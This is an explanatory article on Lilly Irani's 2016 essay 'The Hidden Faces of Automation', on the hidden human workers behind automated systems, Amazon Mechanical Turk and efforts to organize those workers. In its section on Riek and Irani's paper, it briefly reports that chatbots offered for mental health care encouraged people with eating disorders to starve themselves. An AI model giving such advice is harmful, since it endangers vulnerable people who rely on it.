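# Lilly Irani's essay "The Hidden Faces of Automation" (2016)

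## What is the essay, and for whom was it written?

*The hidden faces of automation* is an essay by Lilly Irani, who studies technology and work at the University of California, San Diego. It appeared in December 2016 (volume 23, number 2, pages 34 to 37) in *XRDS: Crossroads*, the student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Irani argues that systems sold as automatic depend on people who train, calibrate and correct them, and that companies gain from keeping those people out of sight.

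Irani wrote the essay for a general reader. Its abstract is two sentences long, and the second is "Automation has hidden human faces." Only one of the essay's six references, Janine Berg's survey of online pieceworkers, comes from an academic journal. The others are a newspaper story, a magazine article, a blog post, a thread from a web forum about online piecework, and the transcript of an interview with the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum.

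Irani earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 2004, then worked in user experience design at Google. There she met data workers, the people who produce, label, clean and check the data that software depends on. In 2013 she finished a doctorate in informatics at the University of California, Irvine and joined the communication department at UC San Diego. By 2016 she was a critic of an occupation she had once practiced and for which many of her readers were training.

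Those readers were a year or two away from jobs in software companies and research labs, where they might well write code that hands small tasks to strangers over the internet. The best-known place to do this was Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT), Amazon's online marketplace for small data tasks that pay by the piece. Sherry Stanley, an AMT worker, told people who do anything with machine learning that "your company or university probably hires workers like me." Her statement opens a later history by Irani, in *Turkopticon*.

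A student can become an employer on AMT before graduating, because academics use the marketplace for surveys and for labeling data. On her website, Irani recounts how a well-meaning researcher intervened in a site where AMT workers review their employers, in the summer of 2014, in ways the workers found harmful. Workers, researchers and Irani then drew up public guidelines for academics who hire on AMT. The guidelines gave workers a standard they could cite, higher than the one in Amazon's terms of service. A university's ethics board is one of the few institutions to which an AMT worker can take a complaint about unpaid wages or a hurtful deception.

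Irani also took her research to policymakers in a five-minute talk at the White House / NYU AINow Summit, where she challenged assumptions common among economists, particularly those in *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The sociologist Antonio Casilli concluded from the talk that a government cannot regulate AI without also regulating the labor markets that supply it. Students, who cannot regulate a market, can still decide how a particular piece of software treats the people whose work it uses.

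### The issue around the essay

At least two other articles in the same issue dealt with software and work, and both were more optimistic about what good design could do.

Jaime Teevan, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *The Future of Microwork*. Microwork is work divided into tasks that take seconds or minutes, usually handed out online and paid by the piece. Teevan was interested in dividing large office tasks this way so that people could get through them a little at a time, an approach she calls microproductivity. In a talk at the University of Washington the following year, Teevan (2017) explained that a working day leaves short gaps, such as in an elevator or before a meeting starts. She proposed changing tasks to fit these gaps, instead of the usual remedy of protecting long blocks of time from interruption. The task's owner can do the pieces ("selfsourcing"), or a crowd of other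 people can ("crowdsourcing"). Her team first tried the idea on writing, according to Microsoft's *Microproductivity* project page, which also lists coding and education as possible uses.

Teevan focuses on the person who owns a task and wants it finished, with the crowd as one of two ways to finish it. Irani starts from the crowd. A two-minute task done in an elevator is a convenience for someone on a salary, but it is a wage, or part of one, for a person who does several hundred such tasks a day. Teevan's idea is compatible with this, but she asked how to divide tasks in a way that works well for the user, and a reader could follow her reasoning without asking how much people are paid for each piece.

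Lee (2016), *Algorithmic Bosses, Robotic Colleagues*, is closer to Irani's essay and is about people managed by software. The article begins five pages after Irani's ends. Min Kyung Lee, a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed drivers for Uber and Lyft, ride services that use software to match drivers to passengers, set fares and track drivers' ratings. Half the drivers she spoke to ignored surge pricing, the temporary rise in fares meant to draw them to busy areas. Some thought it was unfair to customers, and others found that it changed too fast to be useful. Neither company explained why a driver got a particular assignment, so drivers tended to assume odd ones were errors and refuse them. Two had learned from an online forum that Lyft widened a driver's pick-up radius the longer the driver stayed online, so they switched the app off and on at traffic lights to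 avoid distant requests.

Lee also ran an experiment on fairness. Half the groups divided chores or other tasks by discussion, and half used Spliddit, a website whose algorithms divide things in ways that are mathematically provably fair. Participants judged the algorithm's divisions less than fair about a third of the time. Interviews suggested that this was because the algorithm divided tasks as if each person wanted the best outcome for themselves, while some groups would have preferred equal shares to avoid jealousy and some people wanted to give way to others.

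Lee and Irani both care about workers and distrust the idea that efficiency makes a system good. They differ over what is hidden and from whom. Lee's drivers are visible to their passengers but can't see the reasoning of the program that directs them. She therefore proposes explaining the program to workers, with some caution, since drivers who understand the rules can also game them. On AMT, the workers are hidden from the product's users and buyers, and explaining the algorithm would do little about that. Lee ends by saying she is excited about fairer management and workplaces where power is more evenly shared, and she addresses designers who can bring this about. Irani's essay gives the same designers a reason to ask who is already working inside the systems they think of as automatic.

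### How Amazon Mechanical Turk works

Amazon opened AMT in the mid-2000s. According to *Interrupting Invisibilities* (2013), by Irani and her long-time collaborator M. Six Silberman, Amazon's engineers and managers designed it because AI had failed to fully automate the company's own data processing. Irani and Silberman describe the result as a simulation of machines by low-status workers scattered around the world. In the general technique, which programmers call human computation, a program sends people the steps it cannot do and uses their answers as if a machine had produced them.

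Employers on AMT are called requesters, and may be companies, researchers or individual programmers. Google, Twitter and Amazon have been requesters. The tasks, which Amazon calls Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, include judging whether search results are relevant, transcribing, translating, moderating content, cleaning data and answering surveys.

Suppose a requester has 10,000 photographs and wants to know which of them show a bicycle. The job would run roughly like this:

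1. The requester posts the photographs as a batch of tasks and sets a price, say three cents for each answer. Amazon charges a fee on top.
2. The requester decides who may take the tasks. The usual filter is the approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters have accepted, and many ask for 95 percent or more.
3. Workers who pass the filter see the batch in a list, choose it and start answering. They do not negotiate over the price.
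4. The answers go back to the requester, often straight into a program.
5. The requester accepts or rejects each answer. Acceptance releases the three cents. After a rejection the requester keeps the answer and pays nothing.

A hypothetical worker who needs 20 seconds for each photograph gets through 180 in an hour and earns $5.40, if the requester accepts them all. That fits the "few dollars an hour" that Irani and Silberman report. It is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, but it is legal because AMT workers count as independent contractors. They also have no claim to overtime pay or health insurance.

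Most of the requester's power lies in the last step. Suppose a worker with 1,000 past tasks, 990 of them accepted, labels 200 of the photographs and has them all rejected. The worker loses six dollars and a little over an hour of work. The worker's approval rating also falls from 99 percent to 82.5, which rules out every batch with a 95 percent filter. The requester may never have looked at the answers, since a program can reject them automatically, for instance when they differ from the majority. In *Difference Work*, a published conversation about Irani's research, Irani and Sengul-Jones say that workers may earn pennies at the requester's discretion.

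Workers' main complaint was that they had little recourse when an employer withheld pay. Many of them raised it when Irani and Silberman asked them to draft a bill of rights, though their answers otherwise varied widely. The complaint led the two researchers to build Turkopticon, a tool workers use to review employers. Lee's drivers had a similar problem, since a low customer rating could get them removed from the app, but they had at least met the customers who rated them.

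It is hard to say how many people work this way. TechRepublic's *Inside Amazon's clickworker platform*, which uses figures from October 2016, two months before Irani's essay came out, put the number at half a million. That round total doesn't show how many of those people did a task in any given week.

Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, told TechRepublic that in October 2016 about 75 percent of AMT workers were American and 15 to 20 percent were from India, with the rest from other countries. Most of the Americans were women and most of the Indians were men, and the most common birth years were between 1980 and 1990. Some worked for a few minutes a day and some almost around the clock. Judging from her reference list, Irani's source on the workers' demographics was a 2014 thread by a user called clickhappier on Mturkgrind, a forum about AMT.

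### Later readers and citations

The essay has drawn less attention than Irani's longer work. It came up, for example, in the University of Cambridge's *Reading Group #5 on Discussion of Seminar Theme* (2020), a two-hour session on hidden labor that Irani co-facilitated on September 16. The organizers assigned two of her other pieces, one on design thinking and the other the peer-reviewed article *The cultural work of microwork* (2015), along with a study by the historian Simon Schaffer of Charles Babbage's calculating engines and the factory system. The session's page lists "The Hidden Faces of Automation" only among the works that participants mentioned in the chat.

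The session covered more than the American workers who made up most of Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT). An earlier meeting had dealt with how labor gets hidden, and Irani asked whose labor was hidden. Two of the discussants, Bruno Moreschi and Gabriel Pereira, had studied AMT workers in Brazil and found that 30 percent of them relied on the site to make ends meet. Amazon paid these workers in vouchers because they could not receive the money in a bank account, and the value of their pay moved with the dollar.

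Scholars who want a reference for Irani's point seem to prefer her 2015 article, *The cultural work of microwork*. Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), makes a claim very close to the essay's, that machines are never fully autonomous and that AI relies on underpaid and less visible people who label images and step in when a system fails. For this labor, Birhane cites the 2015 article alongside *Ghost Work* (2019), a book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. *Digital Labor* (2025) also lists the article in its bibliography, as one of four works that Irani wrote alone. The preference is unsurprising, since the article is twenty pages long and went through peer review, which a magazine essay for students does not.

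The idea has spread well beyond AMT. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a paper on delivery robots in public space, credits Irani, Gray and Suri, and others with showing that automated systems need hidden human input to run smoothly. It also cites a work by Irani and the roboticist Laurel Riek to dispute the notion that automation frees people from labor.

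## What does the essay argue?

Irani's argument in *The hidden faces of automation* consists of four claims:

1. Automated systems need people to calibrate and train them.
2. They always will.
3. These people stay hidden.
4. Hiding them helps companies, and it props up a story in which technology does the work by itself.

The first three claims are in the abstract, where Irani writes that "we always need people to calibrate and train what we automate." The claim about who benefits comes from an article, *The cultural work of microwork*, and an interview, *Difference Work*, both from the same period, and is not in the abstract. The abstract gives no reasons for its claims, so the examples and reasoning here come from Irani's other writings, not from the essay's four pages.

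### Why automated systems need people

The difficulty lies with what Irani calls cultural data. Irani (2026) defines it most clearly in *Algorithms of Suspicion*, as data containing categories that people produce and change as they deal with one another. Whether a photograph counts as pornography is cultural data, but a temperature reading is not.

Her example is the problem that led Amazon to build AMT. Merchants upload listings for what may be the same pen, often without a standard product number, and Amazon wants a single page for each product. Suppose four listings arrive:

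- Lamy Safari
- Lamy Safari Pen
- Lamy Safari Fountain Pen
- Lamy Fountain Pen Cartridge

Anyone who uses fountain pens can see that the first three titles name one pen and the last names the ink that goes into it. A program that only compares words has trouble with this. Suppose it scores two titles by dividing the number of words they share by the total number of different words across the two. "Lamy Safari" and "Lamy Safari Fountain Pen" share two words out of four, which gives 0.5. "Lamy Safari Fountain Pen" and "Lamy Fountain Pen Cartridge" share three out of five, which gives 0.6. The program rates a pen and a cartridge as a closer match than two names for the same pen. A programmer could add a rule that "cartridge" means a separate product, but the rule would fail for a pen sold "with cartridge."

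Amazon's engineers called the duplicate listings an "insurmountable" problem for AI and had people check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk instead. With enough answers like these, an engineer can also train a model to imitate the workers' judgments, and then needs more answers to test how well the model does.

Someone also has to decide which answers are right. Engineers cannot read thousands of answers, so they commonly give several workers the same question and treat the majority's answer as the truth. In *The cultural work of microwork*, Irani shows how much this method depends on a shared culture. At one meetup, some young engineers joked that they would block any worker who answered a question about cricket correctly, since a correct answer would expose people in India who had misreported their location to get work.

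The same difficulty was involved in a scare in 2018, when academics who ran surveys on AMT suspected that bots were behind a wave of nonsense answers. The research firm CloudResearch tested the respondents and found that they were people, often in South Asia. They did badly on some tasks but did better than Americans on tasks that drew on the respondents' own cultural knowledge.

In Irani's other example, a company scans customers' receipts into budgeting software. Its program reads most of them, AMT workers type in the faded or irregular ones, and the customer sees a finished entry either way. These workers take over when the program fails, whereas the people who sort pens can also help train software.

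Better software does not necessarily reduce this work. Suppose the company receives 10,000 receipts a day and its program fails on 5 percent, so 500 go to people. If the failure rate drops to 3 percent while the number of receipts doubles, 600 go to people.

The robotics company Willow Garage similarly used AMT workers to help its "autonomous" robots clean houses. Its researchers explained that the workers would fill in until AI could recognize everyday objects and plan around them.

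### Will they always need people?

"Always" is a much stronger claim, and the receipts do little to support it. The correct transcription of a faded receipt is whatever the till printed, and that does not change. Better scanning could leave very few receipts for people to type in, and a shop that sends its receipts electronically leaves none.

The pens are better evidence because what counts as one product is a convention. If the maker releases the pen in a new color, a shop can give it its own page or add it as an option on the existing page. The better choice depends on how people shop, and that may change. A model trained on last year's listings would then be out of date and would need new examples from people who knew the new convention.

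This is a good argument that the judgments have to come from people, but it doesn't show that they have to come from paid workers, or from many of them. Shoppers who return a cartridge they bought by mistake also give Amazon evidence that two listings differ, without being paid. A current language model can easily sort the four pen titles because it learned the difference from text that people wrote for other reasons. The model still depends on people, but nobody had to compare pens for it.

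Irani was more cautious before 2016. As a doctoral student, she wrote in *Microworking the Crowd* that a person can trivially find a puppy in a horde of cats, but that training computers to do such things remained an open research problem. That problem has since been solved. She also mentioned Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's more sweeping 1986 claim that such problems were philosophically insurmountable for AI. Then, in *The cultural work of microwork*, she called Amazon Mechanical Turk a stopgap for the AI that computer scientists hoped for. A stopgap is temporary, so the word "always" in the 2016 abstract goes further than her earlier descriptions.

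### How the workers disappear

Irani helped hide such workers herself when she was a designer at Google. The company checked the advertisements beside its search results to make sure they did not link to pornography or sell alcohol, and it hired people in India to review the cases its software could not decide with confidence. Irani had to design the screen that advertisers saw while they waited. She told Sengul-Jones that the screen had to explain that Google was checking the link without revealing that people were doing it. She thinks customers probably imagined a magical algorithm, which was good for business and for the stock price.

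On AMT, workers are also hidden from their employers, the requesters. Each worker appears in the requester's spreadsheet or program only as a string of letters and numbers, next to the time the task took. The requester cannot see whether someone is fitting the work around child care or trying to make the rent. In *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure*, Irani and Silberman describe technologists who work "through" AMT and see a system that runs smoothly.

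Requesters can lose sight of AMT's workers without meaning to hide them, partly because of ordinary programming practice. Programmers learn to call a function, a ready-made piece of code, without worrying about what happens inside it, because nobody could build a large system otherwise. AMT lets them call people in the same way. Some programmers joked that it offered a "Remote Person Call," a play on "remote procedure call," the standard term for running code on someone else's computer. Irani points out that Amazon also didn't have to reorganize, because its engineers could request human labor from their code just as they might have requested AI.

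Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of AMT, defended the design to Irani in 2009. She said that showing employers so little about each worker left them with fewer decisions to make and prevented discrimination by race or gender. That is an advantage, since employers can't reject a worker because of a name or face they never see. But employers could still filter workers by country, and an employer who knows only an ID and a time often can't tell an honest mistake from random clicking.

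Irani thinks software will continue to need people, but that designers and companies could stop hiding them. She and Silberman wrote in 2013 that human computation "currently relies on worker invisibility," and the word "currently" implies that this could change.

### Who benefits from hiding them?

When young companies raise money, venture capitalists usually pay more for shares in a technology company than in one that supplies labor. They expect a technology company to cost a lot at first and then grow without much increase in its running costs. Software fits this pattern because another copy costs almost nothing. A company that sells microwork has to pay someone for every additional task.

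At an industry panel that Irani attended, the head of a crowdsourcing startup wondered aloud whether he was in the staffing business or the software business. A venture capitalist answered that software had the higher multiplier, and he said he had hoped he was investing in a technology company. Investors often estimate a company's value by applying a multiplier to a figure such as its yearly revenue. If the multiplier were two for staffing firms and eight for software firms (these numbers are invented), a microwork company with $10 million in revenue would be worth $20 million if investors saw it as staffing and $80 million if they saw it as software.

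Irani once sat on a panel with a crowdsourcing CEO who wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She told Sengul-Jones she realized then that a public dispute could weaken his pitch to investors. Workers who organize or complain make labor look risky and expensive.

These are two remarks from industry events, and Irani interpreted the note herself. She gives no figures for what any microwork company was worth before and after people noticed its workers. The investor on the panel also knew that the workers existed. According to Irani, the companies offered investors automatic management and a steady flow of replaceable workers. They could admit to having a workforce, provided it looked cheap and unlikely to cause trouble.

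Engineers benefit too, because they can think of themselves as inventors rather than bosses. Irani takes an example from the technology blogger Stig Hammond. When an automatic email system broke down at his workplace, Hammond had Wamique, a rising member of the support staff, sort the emails instead. Colleagues began to call Wamique "the Human API," after the interfaces that connect programs. Hammond considered the work mindless and felt bad about assigning it to someone he respected. On AMT he could have sent it to strangers, and his office would still have felt like a place where everyone did creative work.

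Large requesters use software to manage a great many workers. One requester, Dahn Tamir, told Irani that he could not spend time exchanging email with workers because reading a message cost more than he had paid its sender. Requesters on AMT enter their decisions to pay or not through a program or a spreadsheet upload, so refusing to pay someone, which is a manager's decision, looks to them like data processing.

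Irani calls this effect "cultural work": besides getting tasks done, AMT helps settle who counts as an innovator and who counts as menial labor. Her evidence comes from four years around the industry, including three conferences and several formal interviews with executives. It shows that some engineers were uneasy about handing out tedious work and liked having it out of sight. How much this mattered to them compared with the price is harder to say, since the low price is reason enough to use AMT. Jeff Howe, who wrote *Crowdsourcing*, had his interviews transcribed there for a tenth of what professionals would charge.

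### What the essay's references can support

Two of the essay's six references also appear in *The cultural work of microwork*, where they support the argument about stories and self-image. One is a 2008 blog post by Howe about small businesses on AMT, illustrated with a picture of a primate at a keyboard. Howe described the tasks as "dull, brainless, low-paid" and regretted that computers could not do them. The post is evidence that software needed people in 2008 and of how a crowdsourcing enthusiast regarded the workers.

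The essay also uses the 2007 interview between Feigenbaum and Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher. Irani had previously quoted Feigenbaum's statement that AI "is the manifest destiny of computer science," a reference to the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to spread across North America. An AI researcher who thinks this way can treat human help as a temporary embarrassment on the way to full automation. Irani was probably using the interview to make the same point here, since the essay's abstract begins "As we dream of automation."

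K. Andersen's November 2014 *Vanity Fair* article covers the debate between AI's enthusiasts and its skeptics. It can show how people talked about AI two years before Irani's essay, but it is weak evidence about who does the work because the debate is over what machines might become.

Irani's sources on the workers themselves were a forum thread on AMT demographics and Janine Berg's survey of crowdworkers, which dealt with income security. The thread came from workers, though a forum post is a weaker basis for population figures than a survey. The size of the workforce was also uncertain. A 2020 study that Irani later cited counted just over 120,000 registered workers, far fewer than the half million reported in 2016, and about 30,000 of them were active in a given month.

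Berg was an economist at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency, and her survey is probably the 2016 ILO study whose results Irani reports in *Algorithms of Suspicion*. Almost 85 percent of the AMT workers in that study were in the United States and 15 percent were in India. Ipeirotis's October 2016 estimate of the American share was ten percentage points lower. Among the American workers, 45.2 percent had a college or postgraduate degree, compared with 90.7 percent of the Indian workers. People had joined AMT to supplement their pay from other jobs, to work while caring for children or elderly relatives, or to earn a living with a disability.

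The workers' degrees are evidence against the assumption that people do microwork because they lack the education for anything better. Irani had made a similar point in a Los Angeles Times article, *Here's how members of the burgeoning digital workforce are protecting themselves* (2015), calling data processing on AMT "skilled but undervalued." The education figures don't measure how much skill a particular task takes, since someone with a doctorate can also do a simple task like labeling bicycles.

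The remaining reference is Steve Lohr's August 2014 *New York Times* article, "For big-data scientists, 'janitor work' is key hurdle to insights." It supports the claim that data needs a lot of human preparation before software can use it. But the janitors in Lohr's headline are data scientists with salaries and a desirable job title, so Irani needed her other sources to extend the claim to people earning cents on AMT.

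Irani had already used the word in the title of an earlier essay, *Justice for "Data Janitors"*, which the online magazine *Public Books* published in January 2015, five months after Lohr's article. That essay is probably the forerunner of the *XRDS* one. It opens with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology becomes indistinguishable from magic. Irani returned to that idea in her 2016 White House talk, "The Labor that Makes AI 'Magic,'" and when she told Sengul-Jones that AMT makes programmers look like wizards while its workers power the magic.

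"Justice" in the earlier essay's title implies that somebody owes the janitors something, while "hidden faces" suggests only that readers should look, which suits students who may not have hired anyone yet. The earlier essay is probably also Irani's chapter in Marcus and Zaloom (2019), *Think in Public*, a selection of pieces from *Public Books*. That chapter has up to eighteen pages, while "The Hidden Faces of Automation" has four in *XRDS*.

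## Where does the essay stand in Irani's work on invisible labor?

Irani had been working with some of the people behind automation for eight years when she urged students to notice them in 2016. She and Silberman had started by trying to make workers' problems visible, but by the spring of 2016 they had argued in print that this was not enough. The essay makes the case for noticing these workers to readers who were new to it. Most of Irani's work since then has been about helping workers gain power.

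### A bill of rights and a browser add-on

The bill-of-rights survey, which ran on AMT itself in 2008, brought up more than withheld pay. Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, list eight complaints that kept coming up:

- uncertainty about payment
- arbitrary rejections
- fraudulent tasks
- time limits that were too short
- late pay
- requesters and administrators who did not reply
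- employers' errors that cost workers money
- low pay

Most of these depend on whether a particular requester is honest, careful and willing to answer an email. Other workers often know that, so it made sense to collect what they knew. The Turkopticon add-on shows workers what others have written about each requester as they browse AMT for tasks, and it has a short form for adding a review.

Irani dates the start of Turkopticon to 2009 in her December 2025 chapter on the project, but she also quotes a newsletter that gives 2008, written by Krystal Kauffman, a worker who became the project's lead organizer. The dates probably differ because the survey took place in 2008 and the launch in 2009.

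About 17,500 people had signed up for Turkopticon by 2013, according to *Interrupting Invisibilities*. Three years later it had 55,000 registered users, 287,000 reviews of 42,000 employers and 20,000 visitors a month. Irani's chapter also gives 20,000 as the monthly peak, but describes them as workers writing reviews. That can't have been true for long, because 20,000 people writing one review a month would have produced all 287,000 in little more than 14 months. Most of them must have come to read reviews, which still serves the tool's purpose of helping workers avoid bad batches.

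Independent evidence suggests that a requester's reputation is worth money to workers. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov had a worker do tasks on AMT without knowing which requesters had good reputations. Working only for those with good reputations would have raised the worker's wages by 40 percent. In a second experiment, requesters with good reputations attracted work of the same quality twice as fast.

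Turkopticon's reviews do not recover anyone's pay, though, and the site gave Amazon an excuse. By 2013, AMT's executives answered questions about why they did not fix the system by saying that "the community" handled the problems. They gave Turkopticon as one example, as its founders complained in *Interrupting Invisibilities*.

### Dynamo

Reviews help individual workers avoid bad requesters. Irani and a group at Stanford built Dynamo, a website that opened in 2014, so that workers could act together.

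Workers were afraid that Amazon would suspend anyone it caught organizing. To join Dynamo, a worker completed a task on AMT that was open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks, and received a single-use code. Dynamo kept no record linking the code to the worker's AMT account, and it offered random screen names such as "light_dragonfly." Members could propose an idea in 140 characters. The idea became a campaign if at least 25 people voted for it and more people voted for it than against it.

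*We Are Dynamo* (2015), by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, reports that 470 workers registered in the first six months. They discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns.

One campaign produced the guidelines for academic requesters. They were a response to an experiment in which a researcher planted fake requesters and reviews on Turkopticon to measure how ratings affected workers. A university ethics board had approved the experiment. Workers spent at least 50 hours over two days trying to find out who was behind it.

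The guidelines, which Turkopticon (2014) hosts and is now updating, cover many of the complaints from 2008. Under them, researchers should give their full names and an email address for their ethics board, and approve work within about seven days. They should not reject an answer only because it differs from most other workers' answers. They also should not block workers just to stop them from taking a survey twice, because Amazon may suspend workers whom requesters block.

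The guidelines also set a minimum of 10 cents a minute, or $6 an hour, which is less than the federal minimum wage. According to the text, some workers considered as much as $22 an hour fair. Perhaps too few people would have signed if the minimum had been higher. In total, 171 workers and 45 researchers signed the guidelines.

The guidelines reached at least one ethics board. Slides on AMT from Stanford University link to the guidelines and describe a 50-minute survey that paid $5, the guidelines' minimum. The researcher had rejected people for failing to check a box on the consent form. After three similar complaints, the board's adviser told the researcher to accept all the work and pay for it, though the adviser might have said the same without the guidelines.

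The other campaign asked workers to write to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, so that he and the public would see them as human beings. Twenty-one workers posted their letters publicly. One worker worried that the publicity would attract lawmakers and put the whole system at risk.

Both campaigns nearly collapsed. The guidelines sat half finished until one worker spent twenty hours completing a draft. The researchers set deadlines, wrote missing passages, calmed arguments and found a journalist for the letter writers. Salehi and colleagues concluded that they could not have automated this labor, because it required knowing the people involved and having their trust.

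### Saviors and sweatshops

Turkopticon attracted 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015, with headlines such as "Union 2.0" and "The Dystopian Digital Sweatshop that Makes the Internet Run." Workers who followed the coverage on their forums noticed that the articles repeated the same story, in which technologists had built a sweatshop and other technologists had come to fix it. In this story, which Irani and Silberman call the "design savior complex," the workers appeared mainly as victims.

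Kristy Milland, who ran the workers' forum TurkerNation, pointed out that press coverage had the worse effect of attracting people who wanted cheap labor. Journalists expected to shock readers by reporting that workers made $1 or $2 an hour, but some readers learned from the reports where to get data processed cheaply and became requesters. Milland gave no figures, but her observation is a serious problem for anyone who expects exposure alone to improve pay.

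The articles also left out much of the technical work done by workers. A worker known as Miku ran a copy of Turkopticon for use when the main server was slow, and the founders did not find out until 2013. Another, Tjololo, wrote a program that put Turkopticon's ratings into forum posts. When a startup offered to buy Turkopticon, Irani and Silberman refused on the grounds that workers had created much of its value.

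The two of them changed how they dealt with publicity. They stopped helping journalists who would not interview workers. When the organizer of an online course invited them to speak as experts on AMT, they referred him to Rochelle LaPlante, a worker and forum moderator.

They also decided that better publicity would not solve the problem. "Showing the creativity is not enough," they wrote. Their example is a startup that buys translations through AMT, presents itself as partly automated and attracts investors as a software company. Even if everyone learned how skilled its translators were, the startup could still pay them by the phrase, and its owners would keep the gain in the company's value.

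That paper came out in May 2016, seven months before *The hidden faces of automation*. The essay's abstract goes less far than the paper, since it says only that people are there and hidden. But the paper ends by urging computing researchers to think about the stories they tell about labor, including the ones they tell students, and Irani wrote the essay for a student magazine.

### Workers take over Turkopticon

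Irani's chapter reports that by 2019, ten years of shared reviews had not led to the organized struggle she and Silberman had hoped for. Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the complaints, and it had benefited from Turkopticon by leaving the repairs to unpaid outsiders. The volunteers maintaining the tool were burning out, and Irani was tired of doing free work for a system she thought harmful.

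She found a grant and invited everyone who had contributed a review to attend a series of workshops, and forty workers took part. The plan had been to hire an organizer, but the group decided to train workers and their allies to organize instead. A committee with members from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela took charge, and only workers could vote on key decisions.

The software was harder to hand over. Two workers started learning web programming, but learning to maintain the whole system would have taken years. Ready-made publishing tools either could not do the job or cost too much. Volunteer programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, eventually agreed to maintain the software under the workers' direction.

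The committee could not simply form a union and bargain over pay, because US antitrust law treats independent contractors as businesses, and workers who agree on a price risk being accused of price fixing. Workers also disagreed bitterly about pay. In 2020 the committee surveyed workers to find a problem they did agree on, and they agreed on mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a large batch of finished work.

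Its petition asked Amazon to limit the damage to workers' approval ratings. Amazon could, for example, count only the first ten rejections a day when a requester rejected everything. The worker who had 200 bicycle labels rejected would then drop from 99 percent to 98 instead of 82.5, and could still take tasks that required 95, but would still lose the six dollars.

The petition gathered a few thousand signatures. The organizers brought one of the hidden workers to their last meeting with Amazon. Her rating had fallen so far that she could no longer work on the site. Krista Pawlowski, one of the organizers, recalled that Amazon's representatives admitted the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records.

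In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its tasks, which paid a penny each. Six months later Amazon acknowledged that an error in the requester's code had caused the rejections, but refused to compensate the workers for their lost pay or damaged ratings. The lost pay came to about $700, so the cost can hardly explain the refusal. Amazon may not have wanted to become responsible for what requesters owe.

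The organizers have had more success with individual cases. They get mistakenly suspended accounts reinstated, and they send AMT's staff a weekly report on requesters who reject a lot of work. This helps workers, but Amazon could do this monitoring itself, which was Irani's objection to the old arrangement.

Irani concedes that the campaigns have not won their demands, but she thinks they have strengthened the workers' relationships and alliances and taught the workers how Amazon operates. She co-founded the project she is describing, and she says she left some things out to protect the organizers, so an outsider can't easily check those gains. In 2024 the committee widened its work to all data workers, because much of the labeling for AI had moved to other companies.

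### Writing for scholars and engineers

Irani's interest in organizing also shaped how she judged other people's books. *Heteromation* (2017), by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, is about companies that profit from what people do around computers while giving them little or nothing in return. One example is the "self-service" banking kiosk in Brazil, where shopkeepers help customers, fix problems and give advice but receive no share of the bank's earnings. In *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021), Irani praises Ekbia and Nardi for connecting such cases with data work and online games.

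Irani criticizes Ekbia and Nardi's book for overlooking feminist scholarship and studies of race, which help explain why some people's work seems menial or easy to automate. She also objects that when they imagine a better future, they debate economists and business writers but neglect the movements already fighting for control over technology. By then Irani had spent two years helping to build a small movement of this kind.

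Irani wrote for the essay's audience again with the roboticist Laurel Riek. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) is for technologists, including students. It borrows a method from labor organizers called inoculation, which means telling people the arguments they are going to hear, along with replies. The paper responds to five arguments for automation.

Riek and Irani agree that robots should clear mines and toxic waste. But many jobs are dirty or dull because of how employers run them. Caring for old people can be a good job if the worker has enough time, equipment and pay. Workers should judge for themselves which parts of their jobs they want to lose.

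Labor shortages usually stem from problems such as low pay, the cost of child care or tight public budgets. Mental health care lacks staff partly because insurers and governments pay too little for it. Companies offered chatbots instead, and some of these encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves.

Riek and Irani question the promise that AI will help workers rather than replace them. Staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise worked with AI tools meant to assist them, and within about a year they had unwittingly helped automate key parts of their own jobs. Riek and Irani also mention a patient-lifting robot that a Japanese nursing home put in a closet after a few days. That is a reason to doubt the robot, but only the office tools support the claim that assistance turns into replacement.

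They question the claim that automation will create better jobs. Over the past 30 years, they say, automation has removed more work than it has created, and many of the new jobs consist of rescuing machines, such as self-checkouts and robots that get stuck. "Robot wrangling will always be necessary," they write, which is close to the essay's claim about calibration and training, but here they also ask whether it can be a good job. Workplaces with similar machines differ in who has control. At a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, with strong unions, machinists decide how to use automated tools to make a part. At the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere, engineers dictate the process.

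Automation may not give us more leisure. American women did not spend less time on housework after they got washing machines, because standards of cleanliness rose. Employers can likewise fill the time a machine saves with more work, unless workers have the power to refuse.

The replies vary in strength, and the one about jobs relies on averages, which are weak evidence about any particular machine. But in nearly all of them, the outcome depends on what workers can demand. Riek and Irani also repeat the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's warning that making work visible can lead to more surveillance and control.

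### When the software suspects a worker

AMT workers are hidden from requesters, but Amazon watches them closely. In *Algorithms of Suspicion* (June 2026), Irani examines what happens when Amazon's fraud-detection software suspends a worker's account. The worker loses access to jobs and sometimes to money already earned, often without learning why.

Amazon requires each account to belong to one person. Some Indian workers who cannot get an account break this rule by sharing one, working in shifts and dividing the pay. Other people only appear to break it. A mother and son each had their own account, but Amazon suspended both because they logged in from the same house and so shared an internet address. Turkopticon's organizers took the case to a manager, who explained that the rule stops people from answering the same research survey twice. Amazon admitted its mistake, restored the accounts,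 and gave the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

Irani argues that Amazon has little reason to avoid such mistakes. It loses sales if it wrongly blocks shoppers, but it has more applicants for AMT than it wants. The law does not help much either. A California law requires online marketplaces to state in writing their grounds for suspending users, but lets them withhold anything that would hinder fraud prevention. Her account of the software is less certain, since she relies partly on patents, which describe what a company might do.

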